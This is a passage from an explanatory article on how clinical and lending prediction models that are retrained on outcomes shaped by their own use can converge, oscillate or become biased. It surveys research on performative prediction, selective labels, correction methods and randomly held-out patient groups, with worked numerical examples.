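In the retraining simulation, performance fell over the first one or two rounds and then roughly levelled off. Perdomo and colleagues had developed a general theory of such loops in 2020, under the name performative prediction. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, restate its main theorem. If a hospital starts from two different models and retrains each on the data it produces, the distance between them shrinks at each round by at least a factor of:

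*εβ*/*γ*

Here *ε* measures how far the data shift when the model changes, *β* measures how strongly a shift in the data changes the direction in which training moves the model, and *γ* measures how sharply the training error rises as the model moves away from its best setting. If the result is below 1, repeated retraining converges on a stable model, which best fits the data its own use produces. If the result is 0.5, for example, each retraining at least halves the remaining distance to the stable model.

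A model can be accurate and stable under retraining and still be bad for patients. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, consider a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. Suppose doctors give full treatment at a predicted risk of 50% and proportionally less below that. The first model predicts 50%, so similar patients get full treatment and 10% of them have the event. The retrained model predicts 10%, so the next patients get a fifth of the treatment and 42% have the event. Later models predict 42%, 16% and 37%, and the predictions settle at about 28%. The model is then accurate, but patients get little more than half the full treatment, and nearly three times as many have the event as under the first model.

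If doctors instead give full treatment above 25% and none below, the predictions alternate between 50% and 10% forever. Liley, Emerson and colleagues prove in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) that if a higher score always leads to more preventive treatment, predictions either converge or end up alternating between two values. In general, neither result gives the fewest bad outcomes for a fixed treatment budget. They also show that a better method of fitting the model can produce worse measured performance after an update, so a hospital may reject the better method.

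Hospitals retrain models because they assume that the world has changed. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) distinguishes changes with outside causes, such as an ageing population, from changes caused by the model's own use. Retraining is a sensible response to the first kind, but both kinds can lower AUROC in the same way. Keeping the old model is also unsafe if patients really have changed.

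### A model that sees only the cases it accepts

Perdomo and colleagues' theorem assumes that every outcome is eventually recorded. Valdrighi and colleagues drop that assumption and study a model whose predictions also determine which outcomes are recorded, as when a bank learns about repayment only from the applicants it accepts. They show with a small example that retraining can then go wrong even if the model does not affect anyone's behaviour.

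Of 100 loan applicants, 10 have *x* = 1 and 90 have *x* = −1. All 100 would repay. The model predicts a repayment probability of 1/(1 + e^−*θx*), where training can set *θ* anywhere from zero to some maximum, and the bank accepts anyone with a prediction of at least 50%. Trained on all 100 outcomes, the model would have *θ* = 0 and predict 50% for everyone, the best this crude formula can do. But if *θ* starts above zero, the bank accepts only the 10 applicants with *x* = 1. All of them repay, so retraining on their outcomes raises *θ* to its maximum. If the maximum is 3, the model predicts 95% for the accepted applicants and 5% for the 90 rejected ones, who would also have repaid.

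The example shows how large the error can be, but it depends on an unusually rigid model. If the formula included a constant term, the 10 accepted applicants would be enough for the model to learn that everyone repays. In a hospital, the danger is greatest when untested patients differ from tested ones in ways that require the model to extrapolate.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose training on known outcomes for accepted cases and pessimistic estimates for the rest. The estimates rely on a limit on how fast risk can change between similar people. If accepted applicants with a certain credit score repay 70% of the time, and the probability can change by at most 15 percentage points per unit of score, rejected applicants one unit lower must repay between 55% and 85% of the time. Of the methods tested in a simulated lending market with 400 rounds of retraining, this one came closest to the model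 that full information would have produced. The limit cannot be estimated from accepted cases alone. When the researchers estimated it, they used a small group of applicants accepted at random.

### Recording, excluding and correcting

Vaid and colleagues tried two fixes that require the hospital to record which predictions doctors acted on. One adds this information to the model as an input, and the other drops the affected patients from the training data. In the retraining simulation, the fixes mostly restored average precision but not specificity. For the new model predicting death, they helped to varying degrees at low intervention rates and made no noticeable difference at high ones.

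The neglect rule may explain why specificity did not recover. It drops patients whose alerts doctors acted on, including those whose deaths were averted, but the added deaths stay in the data because they are among patients who had no alert.

Each repair also has its own weakness. Models with the extra input relied on it too heavily and did worse on later patients. The input can also make treatment appear to raise risk, as referral would have done in Kaiser's records. To use exclusion without good records of which patients were affected, a hospital would have to drop every flagged patient. In the imaginary group with a 10% death rate, that would remove about 5,350 of the 10,000 patients and 900 of the 1,000 deaths. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid still urges hospitals to start tracking affected patients promptly, because most proposed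 repairs need this information.

Ansari and colleagues correct the evaluation instead. Their formula for PPV needs the change in the outcome rate that the model caused, which they estimate as follows:

effect of the model = (effect of treatment × share treated) after launch − (effect of treatment × share treated) before launch

If treatment lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points and the share of patients treated rises from 20% to 26%, the model has lowered the death rate by 0.6 points. The evaluator can then correct sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value. This correction worked well in simulations, but it requires an unbiased estimate of the treatment's effect, and doctors' unrecorded reasons for treating someone can bias that estimate. It will also be wrong if low scores lead to neglect, because it accounts only for effects on flagged patients.

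Liley and colleagues also describe a strategy that keeps the old model. Doctors act on the original score first, then on a second score trained to predict the risk that remains, and so on. Each model is used under the conditions it was trained for. But patients need repeated rounds of treatment, the cost of which may have no limit, and the predictions became chaotic in some of the simulations.

### Keeping some patients outside the loop

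The most direct remedy is to retrain only on a hold-out set, the random group of patients without scores that Chislett and colleagues recommend. They point out that comparing this group with the other patients also amounts to a trial of the model.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues work out how large the group should be. Let *N* be the number of patients between updates, *n* the number held out, *k*₁ the average harm to a patient without a score, and *k*₂(*n*) the average harm to a patient whose score comes from a model trained on *n* patients. The total harm is:

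*k*₁*n* + *k*₂(*n*)(*N* − *n*)

A larger group leaves more patients without a score but makes the next model more accurate for everyone else. The researchers applied this to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, they calculated a best group size of 10,271 by one method and 13,313 by another, or about 3% of the women. These sizes are only rough, because the researchers had to use synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with *n*, and because their printed formulas treat aspirin as removing 63% of the risk, although they write in the text that 63% of the risk remains.

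They also prove that, as the population grows, a hold-out set eventually does less total harm than never updating, retraining on all the records, or any other method with a lasting bias. The proof assumes that risks keep drifting and that a more accurate score leads to better care. It does not show that a hold-out set is best for a single hospital.

The best number of patients to hold out, *n*, grows roughly with the square root of the total, *N*, so a smaller hospital group would hold out a larger share. A group with 25,000 intensive-care admissions between updates has a sixteenth as many patients as the pre-eclampsia example, so by this rule it would hold out a quarter as many, about 2,600. That is 10% of its patients instead of 3%. At a death rate of 5%, the held-out patients would include only about 130 deaths from which to train a new model.

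Doctors may also learn from the scores they see and apply what they learn to patients who have no score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning some doctors only to held-out patients, if that is ethically acceptable. The other doctors' experience with the score would then have less influence on the hold-out group.

A hospital could measure the neglect that Vaid and colleagues had to assume, even with a held-out group too small for retraining. It would compute the held-out patients' scores afterwards and compare death rates among low-scoring patients in the two groups. If relying on low scores raised those patients' death rate from 1% to 2%, as the 1% rule does when 5% of all patients die, the hospital would have nearly a 90% chance of detecting the increase with a hold-out set of 2,600 patients.
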